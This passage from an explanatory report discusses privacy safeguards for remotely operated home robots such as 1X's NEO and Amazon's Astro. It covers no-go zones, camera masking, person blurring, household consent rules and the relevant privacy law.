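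### From a map to a boundary

Robot vacuums already have no-go zones, mostly to keep them from getting stuck. The examples in TP-Link's *How to set blocked areas using No-Go Zones and Virtual Wall* are pet bowls, carpets and clutter. A vacuum that strays 20 centimetres into a no-go zone may catch a carpet fringe in its brush. If a remotely operated robot makes the same error, the operator could see someone getting dressed, so privacy zones have to be more reliable than vacuum no-go zones.

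The basic method is the same for both:

1. The robot travels through the home and builds a map from its cameras or other sensors.
2. The owner marks an area on the map in an app. TP-Link's owners can draw a rectangle or a "virtual wall", a line that the vacuum won't cross.
3. While the robot works, it estimates its own position by comparing what it senses with the map.
4. Before each movement, software checks whether the robot would cross the boundary, and refuses the movement if so.

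The owner can therefore exclude a room only after the robot has mapped it. In Amazon's instructions for Astro, a wheeled home robot with a camera on a telescopic mast, the owner opens the finished map in the app, selects the "Out of Bounds" tool, adds a zone and saves it. By then Astro may already have toured the bedroom. Closing the bedroom door keeps the robot out during the first tour, but unless it treats every unmapped area as forbidden, it may explore the bedroom the first time someone leaves the door open.

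The third step is usually the weakest, because a robot's estimate of its position is never exact. A walking robot can keep track of its steps and turns, but small errors add up. If its estimate of its direction is wrong by 5 degrees, it will be about half a metre off course after 6 metres. It corrects itself by recognising things it has seen before, such as a door frame or a bookcase, but this can fail if someone has moved the bookcase.

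Amazon warns that floor-length mirrors and windows, glass tables and shiny appliances can also confuse Astro. According to Amazon's *Get Ready to Welcome Astro*, the robot comes with stickers that help it recognise these surfaces. If Astro can't find its charger, Amazon tells owners to check that nobody has moved the charger from its mapped location and, if nothing else works, to repeat the exploration. An owner who deletes a map and starts again should check that the zones are still there, since they were part of the old map.

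Designers can allow for position errors by keeping the robot back from the boundary. If its position estimate may be off by 20 centimetres and its arm reaches 60 centimetres ahead, its feet have to stay 80 centimetres away to keep its hands out. In a hallway 90 centimetres wide, that margin would stop the robot from passing the bedroom door. A separate limit on the arms would let it walk by with its hands at its sides.

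### Whether the boundary binds the operator

To apply to everyone, a no-go zone has to be enforced just before the motors, where all movement commands arrive, whether from the robot's software, the operator or the owner's headset. The simplest way to build a zone is to make the route planner avoid it, since a robot that works alone usually plans a route first. But an operator who steers by hand doesn't need the planner and could drive the robot into the zone.

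Press accounts of NEO differ on whether the excluded zones apply only to remote operation or also when the robot acts on its own. Oitzman describes areas "where the robot will never go", and SMARTmania also reports that the robot stays out altogether. In another account, 1X promises that owners can mark places, such as bedrooms and bathrooms, that the robot can't enter "under remote control", which would leave it free to go there by itself.

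It is also unclear whether someone using the app could send Astro into an out-of-bounds zone when it isn't on patrol. In advice on stopping the robot from setting off burglar alarms, Amazon writes that Astro can't enter these zones "while on patrol".

| | NEO, as announced | Amazon Astro |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a zone | The owner marks areas such as a bedroom or bathroom | The owner draws zones on a finished map in the app |
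| Robot moving by itself | Barred, according to Oitzman and SMARTmania; possibly allowed in the account that limits only remote control | Barred on patrol |
| Person directing it from elsewhere | Barred in all three accounts | Not settled by the statement about patrols |
| Cameras looking into a zone | No announced limit | The zone restricts movement, not the view |

The choice between the two versions of NEO's zones affects which chores it can do. SMARTmania points out that a robot barred from the bathroom won't clean it, even by itself. The looser version, which keeps out only operators, would let NEO clean there on its own, but SMARTmania also reports that the first owners' robots will manage only basic tasks without an Expert. If cleaning a bathroom isn't one of them, a household that keeps operators out will have to clean it by hand.

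It would make sense to offer both zones that bar the robot and zones that bar only operators. A family might bar the robot completely from a teenager's room but let it clean the bathroom on its own. If it got stuck there with a wet cloth in its hand, it would have to walk out before an operator could connect. Its cameras would still be on in the bathroom, though, and barring operators wouldn't stop the robot from sending sensor data to 1X's servers, which 1X says it occasionally does while working alone.

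The household can often move a chore out of an excluded room instead of letting the robot in. If the laundry basket is in the hallway, the robot doesn't need to enter the bedroom to fetch it. The owner could lift the ban on a bathroom for one booked half hour, after putting the medicines away. The app should restore the ban automatically, because owners will sometimes forget to.

### The view through an open door

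Keeping the robot's body out of a room doesn't keep its cameras from looking in. Suppose the camera is 1 metre in front of the middle of an open doorway that is 0.8 metres wide. The lines of sight past the two door posts spread apart in proportion to their distance from the camera. A wall 3 metres beyond the doorway is 4 metres from the camera, so the visible strip of that wall is four times as wide as the doorway:

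0.8 × (1 + 3) ÷ 1 = 3.2 metres

The operator also sees the floor between the doorway and that strip. If no furniture is in the way, this is about 6 square metres, or half the floor of a bedroom 4 metres wide and 3 metres deep. When the robot is 2 metres back from the doorway, the strip narrows to 2 metres and the operator sees about a third of the floor, but can see other parts of the room by moving the robot sideways.

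A camera's height also affects what it can see. Astro's mast can raise its camera 3½ feet from the floor, enough to see over most kitchen counters, according to AARP's *Can a Robot Be a Good Companion for Your Older Loved One?*. NEO's cameras are at an adult's eye level and can look down on a bed or a desk from the hallway.

A closed door keeps a robot out of a room without any software, unless the robot can open doors. NEO can, so a no-go zone has to cover the door handle as well as the floor behind the door. Some households also can't keep every door closed, for instance because a cat needs to get to its litter tray or a parent wants to hear a baby.

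When a door is open, the robot needs view masking, which hides a place in the picture regardless of who or what is there. Makers of fixed security cameras already offer this. With the cameras covered in Arlo's *Privacy Zones FAQ*, the owner selects part of the picture once, and the camera hides it in both the live stream and the recordings. This works because a fixed camera always shows a given place, such as a neighbour's window, in the same part of the picture.

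As a robot walks, the doorway of an excluded room changes position and shape in every picture. Software can use the map and the robot's estimated position to calculate where to mask the doorway, but errors in that estimate leave part of the room visible. If the robot is 20 centimetres further to one side than estimated, the mask will miss a quarter of a doorway 80 centimetres wide. It's safer for the software to find the door frame in the picture and extend the mask a little beyond it. If the software can't determine the robot's position, it should black out the whole picture and stop the robot. A mirror in the hallway can still show the bedroom in a part of the picture that the mask doesn't cover.

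### Conversations behind the wall

BGR reports that NEO's operator can hear as well as see through the robot. None of the three accounts of NEO's no-go zones mentions the microphones. When the robot is in the hallway, its operator might therefore hear a phone call in a bedroom the robot is barred from entering, because sound passes through an open door and often through a closed one.

The simplest protection is to send the operator no sound unless the task needs it. An operator can fold towels without hearing the family. The robot's own software could still listen for "stop" and pass on only words addressed to the robot, such as a warning about a cat underfoot. Changing the pitch of people's voices would be a worse solution, because it makes speakers harder to recognise but leaves their words intelligible.

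*Privacy at Home* (Schulz, Herstad and Holone, 2018) describes radio sensors that can detect breathing or a heartbeat from several metres away, even through walls. Neither a boundary on the floor nor a mask over the doorway would affect such a sensor. 1X lists none in NEO's specifications, but a household considering another robot should check whether it has one.

### Finding people and blurring them

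A filter that hides people has to find each person in every picture and change the pixels that show them before sending the picture to the operator. The software in Google Cloud's *Person blur guide* can cover the face or the whole body with a blur or a black box. It processes five pictures a second. That may be fine for stored video, but NEO walks at 1.4 metres a second and would move 28 centimetres between pictures, which would make it hard to steer around a toddler.

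A filter can also fail to detect someone. Suppose a person is in view throughout a 30-minute session and the robot sends 30 pictures a second. If the software misses the person in 1 per cent of the 54,000 pictures, the operator sees 540 unblurred pictures, which last 18 seconds in total. Sending five pictures a second would reduce the number of unblurred pictures to 90 but wouldn't change the total time, because each would stay on the screen for a fifth of a second. The 1 per cent is an illustration, since 1X doesn't appear to have published an error rate for NEO.

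How the misses are spread matters as much as their number. An operator might not notice a single unblurred frame lasting a thirtieth of a second, though anyone with the recording could pause on it. Software can cover such gaps by keeping the blur in place for half a second after it last detected someone. But misses tend to occur in consecutive frames, because whatever hides a person from the software in one frame is usually still there in the next. A child half under a blanket could be visible for all 18 seconds in one stretch. Keeping the blur in place also doesn't help if the software misses someone as they enter the room, because it hasn't blurred them yet.

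To average less than one clear picture per half hour, the software would have to miss fewer than 1 in 54,000 pictures. Makers of existing filters don't claim accuracy close to that. The camera company Axis recommends its AI-based masking for customers who can accept imperfect results in some cases. Its stricter alternative masks everything that changes against a fixed background. This works indoors with steady light, but on a walking robot it would hide almost the whole picture because everything in view keeps moving.

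Earth Rovers, small robots that people drive remotely through parks and other public places, operate in a situation closer to NEO's and have a filter that blurs faces in the front camera's live picture. It works best within about 2 metres, and the company calls it a work in progress. Distant faces are harder for any such filter, because a face 4 metres away covers only a quarter as many pixels as one at 2 metres. People on a living-room sofa will often be more than 2 metres away, and even if their faces are blurred, the operator may recognise them from their build, clothes or usual seat.

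### Whom NEO blurs, and what stays visible

Accounts also differ on whom 1X has promised to blur in NEO's picture. SMARTmania describes blurring people in the picture generally, Oitzman describes an "ability to blur the faces of people with whom it interacts", and according to other reporting, 1X promised to blur anyone who doesn't wish to appear. If the robot blurs only those who object, it has to recognise them, which probably means storing a description of their faces. The people who most want privacy would then have to give the robot more data about themselves. Blurring everyone by default avoids this and protects guests who don't know about the setting.

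Blurring a face leaves the body visible, so it would have done little for the woman whom a test version of a Roomba photographed on the toilet. Covering the whole body protects privacy better, but an operator who can't see where a person is might hit them with the robot's arm. Replacing the person with a plain grey figure would show the operator where the person is without showing their face, clothes or skin.

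Hiding people leaves the rest of the home visible to the operator. A letter on the table can reveal a name, address and debt, and a box of pills can reveal an illness. Even a room with no one in it shows where the doors are and what is worth stealing.

Either the robot or the company's server can do the blurring. If the robot does it, the clear picture need never leave the home, but if the server does it, the server receives a clear picture even though the operator sees a blurred one. The stored recording may also differ from the operator's view. Suprema's *Configure Privacy & Overlay Settings* describes a security system that blurs only the displayed video and runs its analysis software on the original. Arlo's masks cover recordings as well. Published accounts of NEO say that it will blur people but don't make clear whether 1X keeps the original, which it might want for training. An owner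 needs to know this, because blurring the operator's screen doesn't protect against someone who gets hold of a clear recording.

### What viewers worked out from filtered video

The best filter depends on what it is supposed to hide. *Video Manipulation Techniques for the Protection of Privacy in Remote Presence Systems* (Hubers, Andrulis and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes three aims. A filter can prevent the operator from knowing that an object is there, from seeing what is in a certain place, or from seeing an object's details, such as the title of a book, while still showing what kind of object it is.

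Researchers tested filters that obscure private objects in a robot's video on 140 online participants. Each participant watched three short clips from a robot's camera in an office and answered questions about what they saw. For each clip, the researchers randomly assigned the original or one of four altered versions. The altered versions blacked out the private objects, blurred them, replaced them with colours from their surroundings, or simplified them into a cartoon-like picture.

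| What the filter had to hide | What happened |
|---|---|
| The existence of a television, a desktop computer and two laptops | Blacking out and replacing worked best, but some viewers still identified the devices |
| Everything in the hallway beyond a door | Nobody reported anything there after blacking out or replacing; blurring and simplifying worked less well |
| The titles of two of four books on a shelf | Viewers identified none after blacking out or replacing, and 6.25 per cent of the possible titles after blurring; simplifying was no better than the original |

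The filter didn't cover cables, loudspeakers or the computer's case, and these revealed the devices it hid. Black boxes could also draw attention to what they hid. One viewer wrote, "it looked like 2 laptops on chairs blocked by black squares." Similar clues would remain in a home, where a filter may hide a pill bottle but not the pharmacy bag beside it, or a child but not the small shoes by the door.

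Replacing an object avoids the black box but gives the operator a false picture of the room. People who saw the shelf with replaced books counted the fewest books. This error is harmless in a survey, but an operator reaching for the shelf could knock over something the filter had hidden. A visible mask is usually safer than a realistic background for a robot with arms.

The results come from one scene for each aim, with an average of about 28 viewers per version, so even the perfect scores don't rule out occasional failures. The researchers added the filters afterwards with video-editing software, whereas a live filter would have to find the objects by itself while the robot moved. Viewers could also pause and replay the clips, which made their task easier than an operator's in that respect.

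Hubers and colleagues then tested whether hiding things makes an operator worse at the job. Thirty people used a joystick to drive a small wheeled robot through a flat they had never seen. Their task was to imagine they worked for a cleaning agency and list the cleaning supplies in the kitchen and living room. For half of them, the flat had clear signs of children, including a pushchair, toys, family photographs and a baby gate. For the other half, the researchers imitated perfect filters by removing the toys and pushchair, hanging a black sheet over the bedroom doorway and putting blurred copies of the photographs in the frames.

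| | Nothing hidden | Signs of children hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies found, out of 6 | 5.13 | 5.33 |
| Brands identified correctly | 4.73 | 4.40 |
| Agreement that children regularly visit, from 1 to 5 | 3.86 | 2.13 |

The two groups did about equally well at the task, but those in the altered flat were much less likely to think that children came there. However, the task didn't require anything the researchers hid, and the participants only had to look. A robot folding a toddler's pyjamas can't hide from its operator that a toddler lives there, and blurring the pyjamas heavily would make the folding worse. The result is encouraging for chores that don't involve the private objects, such as washing up in a kitchen with a letter on the table.

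### Blurring the whole picture

Software that hides private objects has to recognise them first. In *The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots*, Butler, Huang and colleagues (2015) see a contradiction in relying on this, because one reason to use a human operator is that software can't identify every object in a home. A robot that needs help with an unfamiliar object may also fail to recognise it as private. Butler and colleagues therefore tested filters that alter the whole image without having to recognise anything in it.

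They started with a survey of 50 people recruited by email at the University of Washington. When asked what would concern them about a remotely operated robot at home, 22 named privacy before the survey had mentioned it, and 18 named harm to people or property. Showing the operator less protects privacy but may lead to more damage. Participants worried more about privacy in the bedroom and bathroom than in the living room and kitchen, which is consistent with the rooms that press accounts give as examples of NEO's no-go zones.

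But people don't think of everything they might want to hide. A 29-year-old participant wrote that she hadn't considered credit cards or mail as a privacy concern until the survey asked about them. Keys are also easy to overlook, although someone can copy a key from a photograph. If an app only asks owners to mark private things, they will leave out much of what they would mark if it showed them a list.

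In a second survey, 47 people rated pictures or videos of nine objects, such as a credit card, a pregnancy test and an unmade bed, with four filters:

- An ordinary blur, just strong enough to make most of the text in the pictures illegible.
- An edge filter, which leaves only the outlines of things.
- A "superpixel" filter, which groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into patches and gives each patch its average colour.
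- The same filter with the colours shifted, so that the operator can't recognise a brand by its colours.

Participants preferred the two superpixel filters for privacy. These filters also have an advantage over a blur for operators, because they remove small details but keep the edges an operator needs to guide the robot's hand. In a separate test with people operating a robot, Butler and colleagues found that a small loss in performance could bring a large gain in privacy. The disadvantage of a strong filter also shrank as operators gained experience. This is encouraging for companies with full-time operators, who would have far more practice than anyone in a study, though the researchers tested only one task.

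A filter of fixed strength removes details below a certain size in the picture, but printed text looks twice as large at half the distance. An operator who can't read a bank statement on the table could have the robot pick it up and hold it in front of the camera. Preventing this would require a stronger filter for nearby objects, which would make it harder for the operator to see what the robot's fingers are doing. Few chores require an operator to read more than a label, so software could look for text and blur only that more heavily at close range.

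Butler and colleagues report that Willow Garage, an American robotics company, closed its Heaphy project partly because of privacy concerns. The project let workers from an online marketplace for small jobs operate robots remotely.

### Marking private things by hand

Filters for particular objects become more practical if people tell the robot what to hide. A zone on a map is a poor way to do this for things that move, such as a handbag that may be in the hall on Monday and on the kitchen table on Tuesday. Rueben, Bernieri and colleagues (2016), in *User feedback on physical marker interfaces for protecting visual privacy*, studied this problem using a robot "janitor" that could blur chosen objects in an office. People could choose the objects by clicking on them on a computer screen, pointing at them with a wand, or putting markers on them.

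Rueben, Bernieri and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Physical Marker Interfaces for Protecting Visual Privacy from Mobile Robots* that the screen was faster and easier to use, but that people who used markers that stayed on the objects remembered better what they had marked. In *Effects of Interfaces on Human-Robot Trust* (2022), Hudspeth, Balali and colleagues later extended this research to physical ways of marking out private areas.

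At home, remembering to update the filter may matter more than doing it quickly. An owner who sets up the filter on a screen and later buys a new medicine cabinet won't be reminded to add it if nobody opens that screen. A sticker on the old cabinet is a visible reminder that the new one needs one too. Stickers also let a grandmother without the app mark her diary, if the robot accepts markers from anyone. Whether it should depends on who in the household may set such limits.

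Stickers work only when they face the camera. If the diary is face down or open, the software may not detect the sticker and may show the operator the diary. It could store the sticker's last detected position, but that helps only until someone moves the diary. For especially private things, a closed drawer in a room that the robot can't enter is still safer than a filter.

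## Who in the household may refuse

An owner who approves a session consents to a stranger seeing everyone at home, including people who don't know about the session. Stickers and no-go zones help those people only if the robot also accepts their instructions. 1X describes NEO's controls as being for the owner, and the launch announcement by Jang and colleagues doesn't mention anyone else's consent.

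### What the buyer signs

1X's pre-order terms allow only personal, domestic use, so many of the robots will presumably work around families, but the buyer's other family members are not parties to the agreement. A partner can't claim anything under it and hasn't accepted its limits. One clause caps what 1X owes the buyer at the $200 deposit, but a guest whom the robot films or injures has never agreed to that cap.

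The buyer also consents to 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers the company's website and "other interactions with us". A robot session might count as an interaction, but the policy lists only names, payment details, messages, internet addresses and the pages people view, with no mention of video, sound or maps from a robot. 1X also writes that it does not knowingly collect children's personal information and will delete any it discovers, unless the law requires it to keep the information. It could hardly keep that promise when its employees can see into family homes through NEO, so it will need a different document for the robot. Both texts date from October 2025. Neither the terms of sale nor a privacy notice for the robot appears to be public yet.

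The website policy shows a difficulty that will have to be solved in a notice for the robot. Depending on where they live, people can ask 1X for a copy of their data or its deletion, and the company may ask them to confirm who they are. A customer can do that with an email address and an order number. A cleaner who appears in a recording has no account, so she might have to send 1X a photograph of herself or ask her employer to vouch for her. The company may also refuse a request that would impair the rights of others, and a recording of a family dinner contains data about everyone at the table.

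The pictures from iRobot's test vacuums show that a signed consent form is weak evidence that everyone in a recording agreed to be filmed. One shows a woman on the toilet, and SMARTmania doesn't report whether she was one of the testers who had agreed to at least some filming. She may have been a tester's flatmate or guest, in which case someone else had agreed for her. A worker labelling the picture in Venezuela could hardly have known whether she had agreed herself.

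### Who controls the devices in a shared home

Researchers have studied a similar imbalance in smart-home devices such as phone-controlled locks, speakers and cameras. *Enabling Multi-user Controls in Smart Home Devices* (Jang, Chhabra and Prasad, 2017) describes how one family member often buys a device and links it to their own account, although the whole home uses it. Most devices at the time gave a person either complete access or none. If a home robot worked the same way, an owner who wanted to let her teenager stop a session would also have to let him start one and steer the robot from school.

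Zeng, Mare and Roesner interviewed fifteen smart-home users for *End User Security and Privacy Concerns with Smart Homes* and reported that the person who administers the system differed in concerns and power from the other people in the home. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common this is. For *We Just Use What They Give Us*, Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021) surveyed a larger group on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and then held one-hour interviews. They call the people who set up devices "pilot users" and the others "passenger users". They found that this division was common in homes with several users and affected the habits people formed around their devices. A passenger user of NEO may never have opened the app that contains the no-go zones.

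Giving everyone the owner's powers would not solve the problem. According to *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* (2024), which draws partly on Geeng and Roesner's *Who's In Control?* (2019), a device's main user has more control in most family homes. Among housemates, each person may be the main user of their own devices, which makes it harder to agree on privacy and creates more ways for things to go wrong. If three housemates each had a full account for one robot, any of them could let an operator in without the other two agreeing.

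A refusal can also affect relationships within the household. *You, Me, and IoT* (2020), which began with 13 interviews in shared American households, examines the benefits and conflicts that connected devices bring to relationships. A teenager who refuses a robot session might start a quarrel about the laundry, but being unable to refuse might lead to a worse one. Any estimate of how often either would happen would be a guess, because the research concerns devices that mostly stay in one place and have no operator.

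### Five rules for one household

Suppose a robot's owner uses a wheelchair. She lives with her partner, who works from home, and their 15-year-old son, and a carer comes every morning. Assume, for illustration, that each of the four has a 10 per cent chance of objecting to a session on any given day, independently of the others. When all four are at home, the chance that a session is refused is 10 per cent if only the owner may refuse, and about 34 per cent if any of them may.

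If the owner and three other people each agree to a session on 90 per cent of days, independently of one another, all four agree on about 66 per cent of days (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656). If only the owner decides, a session is possible on 90 per cent of days. Requiring everyone's agreement therefore rules out sessions on about 89 days a year when the owner would agree to one.

| Rule | Days on which a session is possible | Main weakness |
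|---|---|---|
| The owner alone decides | 90% | The other three can't refuse |
| Any adult present may approve | 99.9% | One yes overrides everyone else's no |
| Everyone present must approve | 66% | One unanswered message blocks the session |
| Each person decides for their own room | 90% in the kitchen, 81% in the son's room | No protection in shared rooms |
| Only the owner may start, but anyone may stop | 66% | People who miss the announcement can't object |

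Letting any adult approve a session ensures that someone at home knows about it, but the session is blocked only if the owner, the partner and the carer all object, which happens on one day in a thousand. The carer could also admit an operator against the owner's wishes. It makes more sense to require approval from both the owner and at least one other adult at home. Sessions would then be possible on about 89 per cent of days, though the son would still have no say.

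Under the rule for separate rooms, the owner decides about shared rooms, and she also has to want the session. The rule gives the son control over his bedroom, where he probably needs it most, and causes the household little inconvenience. However, it doesn't let him refuse a session in a shared room, even when he is eating breakfast there in his pyjamas.

Requiring everyone's approval and letting anyone stop a session both allow a session on 66 per cent of days, but only if everybody notices the request and answers it. Suppose each person misses it on 20 per cent of days. If everyone must approve, each person says yes on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of days, and all four do so on only 27 per cent. If the owner must approve and the others need only stay silent, the session goes ahead on 56 per cent. In about one in sixteen of those sessions, someone who would have refused has missed the request.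 The second rule is much more practical, but it depends on people noticing the announcement.

The assumption of independence also matters, because people may object on the same days, for instance when they have guests or a stomach bug is going round. All four would agree on 90 per cent of days if they always objected together, and on 60 per cent if no two of them ever objected on the same day. If the household could choose between two times a day, and objections to one time were independent of objections to the other, at least one time would suit everyone on 88 per cent of days. The true figure would probably be lower, since someone who refuses at ten because they are ill will probably still be ill at four.

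The rate of 10 per cent is the weakest assumption. If each person refuses on 2 per cent of days, everyone agrees on 92 per cent of days, but if each refuses on 25 per cent, everyone agrees on only 32 per cent. If the son objects to remote operators on principle, he will refuse every day and the household will have no sessions. No voting rule can settle that dispute, because the family disagrees about whether to have such a robot.

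For most homes, the best starting point is probably to let only the owner start a session, let anyone stop it even if that leaves a chore unfinished, and give each person the final say over their own room. Families could adjust these rules as their circumstances change. *Control in Context* (Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues, 2026), a qualitative study of how people control smart homes, recommends making it easier to switch between ways of controlling them and accounting for differences between times and places. For example, a family might let the owner decide alone on weekday afternoons but ask everyone when the son has friends over. *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes* (Zeng and Roesner, 2019) tested designs for shared control in people's own homes. A similar trial would be the best way to find out which rules families keep using.

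### Refusing without an account

A carer or a visiting friend needs a way to refuse that doesn't involve the owner's app. A spoken "stop" is the most obvious option, but it requires them to object aloud in front of the operator and perhaps their own employer. It also excludes people who can't speak clearly, such as some stroke survivors.

A button avoids these problems, and Zeng, Mare and Roesner recommend physical controls on smart-home devices. But if the only button is on the robot's body, someone who doesn't want the operator to see them has to walk up to the cameras to press it. A second button by the bed or the bathroom door would let them refuse before the robot arrives. This button has to reach the robot by radio, so a flat battery could disable the veto without anyone noticing. The button could send a short signal every minute, and the robot could block new sessions when the signals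 stop.

Gestures work across a noisy room and between people who share no language. According to its product page, 1X has built NEO to understand and respond to gestures and expressions, but the company doesn't list a gesture for refusing an operator. A raised palm would be a natural choice. The robot may sometimes mistake a wave to a friend for a refusal, but this does little harm. A bigger drawback is that the operator may have already seen the person by the time the robot sees their hand, so a gesture is better for ending a session than for preventing one.

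The operator can also recognise a refusal that the software misses. Pulling a blanket over one's head or hurrying out of the room is a fairly clear refusal, and an operator can understand it without a list of approved gestures. The company should tell operators to disconnect in such cases and not penalise them for the unfinished chore.

A stop has little value if the owner can tap "resume" a second later, so it should last at least until the end of the booked session. An owner who books another session should have to repeat the announcement and the waiting period. It is harder to decide whether to tell the owner who refused. The app could report only that someone had stopped the session, which would protect a carer who fears for her job, but in a home with two people the owner will still know who it was.

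People also have to realise that there is something to refuse. Schulz and colleagues describe an experiment by Caine, Šabanović and Carter in which older adults did more to protect their privacy in front of a camera than in front of a mobile robot. They also discuss a study in which people were unaware of what a robot could sense, for example that it could see behind itself. A guest who would object to a camera on the wall may therefore ignore the two in NEO's head. Knowing the reason for a recording can also affect whether people accept it. Schulz and colleagues summarise interviews by Syrdal and colleagues in which nobody was completely comfortable with a home robot recording information, but people tolerated it for an obvious purpose. People can better judge whether to object if they are told that an operator has connected to fold the laundry, not just that an operator has connected.

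Even the best button may be useless to the carer, because pressing it means defying the person who pays her. The household could spare her that choice by agreeing in advance not to book sessions while she is working. Blocking two hours every morning would rule out only 14 of the week's 168 hours. It would also protect the owner's privacy, since the carer may be helping her wash and dress.

### When the owner is the one watching

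Suppose a man buys a NEO, sets up the account and pilots the robot from his office to see who his wife is talking to. He has the right phone, fingerprint and password. If the robot checks for a digital signature before opening the video, his will be valid because he is the owner. Better security against outsiders would not protect his wife, and might prevent her from removing his access.

The household needs controls over the owner's remote sessions too. The operator light and the announcement should work the same way for an owner in another city as for a 1X employee, and the owner should not be able to turn them off. When someone at home presses stop, the video should also end for the owner, and only a person beside the robot should be able to restore it. Everyone who lives there should be able to ask the robot for the session log, so that they can see how often the owner has watched.

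An ordinary separation can create the same danger. If the husband moves out and the robot stays, his account still gives him a camera that can walk around his wife's home. She needs a way to disconnect every remote account at the robot itself, such as by holding down a button for ten seconds. This reset could remove remote access without giving her ownership, so that thieves couldn't use it to take over a robot. NEO could then work only on local commands until 1X had settled who owns it. The company's pre-order terms forbid buyers to resell the robot or pass it on to a third party. If the terms of sale contain the same ban, 1X will need an exception for separating couples.

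When someone is violent or controlling, a veto can make secret observation harder, but none of these measures would be enough to make refusal safe. A husband who sees that his wife has stopped a session may punish her when he gets home. He can also order her to accept every session, and the robot will then record her consent. If he lives there, he can reach the reset button as easily as she can. He might even infer from a sudden loss of access that she is planning to leave.

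### When someone depends on the robot

A strong veto can also harm people. The owner in the wheelchair may need the robot to bring her a drink or pick up a phone she has dropped. On the figures above, at least one of the other three people objects on 27 per cent of the days when she wants a session. If each of them can block it, she will go without remote help on those days. A controlling partner could use the veto to abuse her, refusing every session so that she depends on him for each glass of water.

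Part of the answer is to limit what the veto covers. The partner and the son have a strong claim not to be watched by a stranger, but a much weaker one to prevent the robot from helping her. A refusal should therefore disconnect the operator but let the robot keep working on its own. How much this helps depends on what the robot can do alone. Going by the Wall Street Journal's test, NEO might not be able to bring her a drink without an operator.

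The household could agree on a short list of tasks that a disabled owner can't safely go without, which others may delay but not block. The list might include bringing water, food or medicine and picking up a phone. The owner should write it, because a company or a relative could gradually extend it to ordinary housework. The others would get a few minutes' warning so that they could leave the room, and the operator would hear no sound and see people only as grey figures. A son who objected could go to his room in a large house, but in a one-room flat he would have nowhere to go, and the owner's need for a drink would have to outweigh his objection.

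A different operator might also remove some objections. Instead of an Expert, a sister whom the whole family trusts could perhaps steer NEO to the kitchen, using the owner's app and a headset. Rueben and colleagues' studies suggest that people would be more comfortable with her than with a stranger. But she might break more glasses than a trained operator, and if she needed the owner's full account to steer the robot, she could also look into the home whenever she liked.

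The person who depends on the robot isn't always its owner. If a daughter buys a robot for her father and holds the account, he should still be able to refuse ordinary sessions and decide about emergency access, even if she thinks he needs the help.

### The law on other people's consent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats the owner and the company differently. It does not apply to what individuals do for purely personal or household purposes, which probably covers an owner who pilots the robot to look for her keys. But in the 2014 Ryneš case, the EU's Court of Justice refused the household exemption to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street, so an owner whose robot regularly opens the front door might lose it too.

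The company can't use the household exemption. Under the GDPR, whoever decides why and how to use personal data is the "controller", and a company that trains its own software on recordings from homes is very probably a controller for that purpose. It needs a legal ground for using each person's data. A contract with the owner can justify using her data where the contract requires it, but her partner and guests have no contract, so the company would need another ground for them, such as their consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs theirs. Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if a carer could lose her job by refusing.

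If the company relies on its legitimate interests, people have a right to object. But the company normally has a month to respond, and the operator will have finished the task long before then, so this right can't replace a stop button. These questions are mostly about the future, since 1X plans to expand beyond the United States from 2027.

American privacy law varies by state. TechRadar counted 20 states with data privacy laws in April 2025. In Illinois, a biometric data law generally requires companies to get a person's written consent before collecting a scan of their face. According to TechRadar, Sony couldn't sell its robot dog Aibo there because of the robot's abilities, which included recognising family members' faces. The law could also apply to NEO if it has to recognise the people who have asked to be blurred.

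Sound may cause more legal trouble than video. US federal law generally allows someone to listen in on or record a private conversation if one participant consents. California and several other states require everyone in a confidential conversation to consent. Even the federal rule may not cover a remote session. If the owner is at work while her son talks to a friend in the kitchen, she isn't part of the conversation, so her approval doesn't count as a participant's consent. Some US courts have let parents consent for a child in certain circumstances, but that may not extend to the friend. A clear announcement would help the company, because people who keep talking after it may have consented or may no longer expect privacy. Leaving the operator's sound off avoids most of the problem.

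The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13, if the service is aimed at children or the company knows it is dealing with a child. A household robot may not be aimed at children, but an operator who steers it around a toddler knows that one is there. It is less clear whether the company collects information "from" the child in the act's sense. A 15-year-old is too old for this protection, but a parent's legal power to decide for him doesn't justify building a robot that ignores him when he says "stop".

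Two US Supreme Court cases on police searches deal with a similar disagreement between people who share a home, though they don't bind robot companies and are useful only as an analogy. In Georgia v. Randolph (2006), a wife agreed to a search of the couple's house while her husband was present and refused. The court ruled that the police could not rely on her consent against him. In Fernandez v. California (2014), a man refused a search at the door, and the police arrested and removed him. About an hour later they returned and got permission from the woman who lived with him. The court accepted that search because he was no longer there to object.

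If a robot followed the same approach, the son could stop a session while he was at home, but his refusal would lapse when he left for school. That is reasonable for the kitchen, where the operator can no longer see him, but not for his bedroom, where his diary and drawers remain. His refusal there should stay in force until he withdraws it. In Randolph, the court accepted that a resident who is nearby but whom the police don't ask, such as someone asleep in another room, can lose the chance to object. A robot can easily wait or come back later, so there is no comparable reason to let an operator in while someone is asleep on the sofa.

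## Repeated requests and weakened consent

An owner who has approved two hundred harmless sessions may approve the next one without reading the request. This is habituation, in which people respond less and less to a repeated signal that rarely matters. An owner who does read the request may still approve a session they dislike, because refusing would leave the dishes unwashed. Better-designed requests can reduce habituation, but the owner still needs the chore done, and that pressure needs different remedies.

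### How often people read what they approve

In 2011, an Android phone listed everything a new app would be able to use, such as the camera or text messages, before installing it. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online that September, then watched and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory a month later. In each group, 17 per cent paid attention to the list during an installation. In the laboratory group, 42 per cent didn't know such lists existed.

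Only 3 per cent of the online respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allow. But a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe in detail a time when they cancelled an installation because of its permissions, so the lists helped a minority.

The researchers themselves wrote one question on the assumption that an app needed permission to reach the phone's photo library, and later discovered that every app could view and edit the library without asking. People may assume that something can't happen if nobody has asked them about it. A NEO owner who refuses every session could wrongly assume that 1X receives no sensor data, but the robot still sends some while it works alone.

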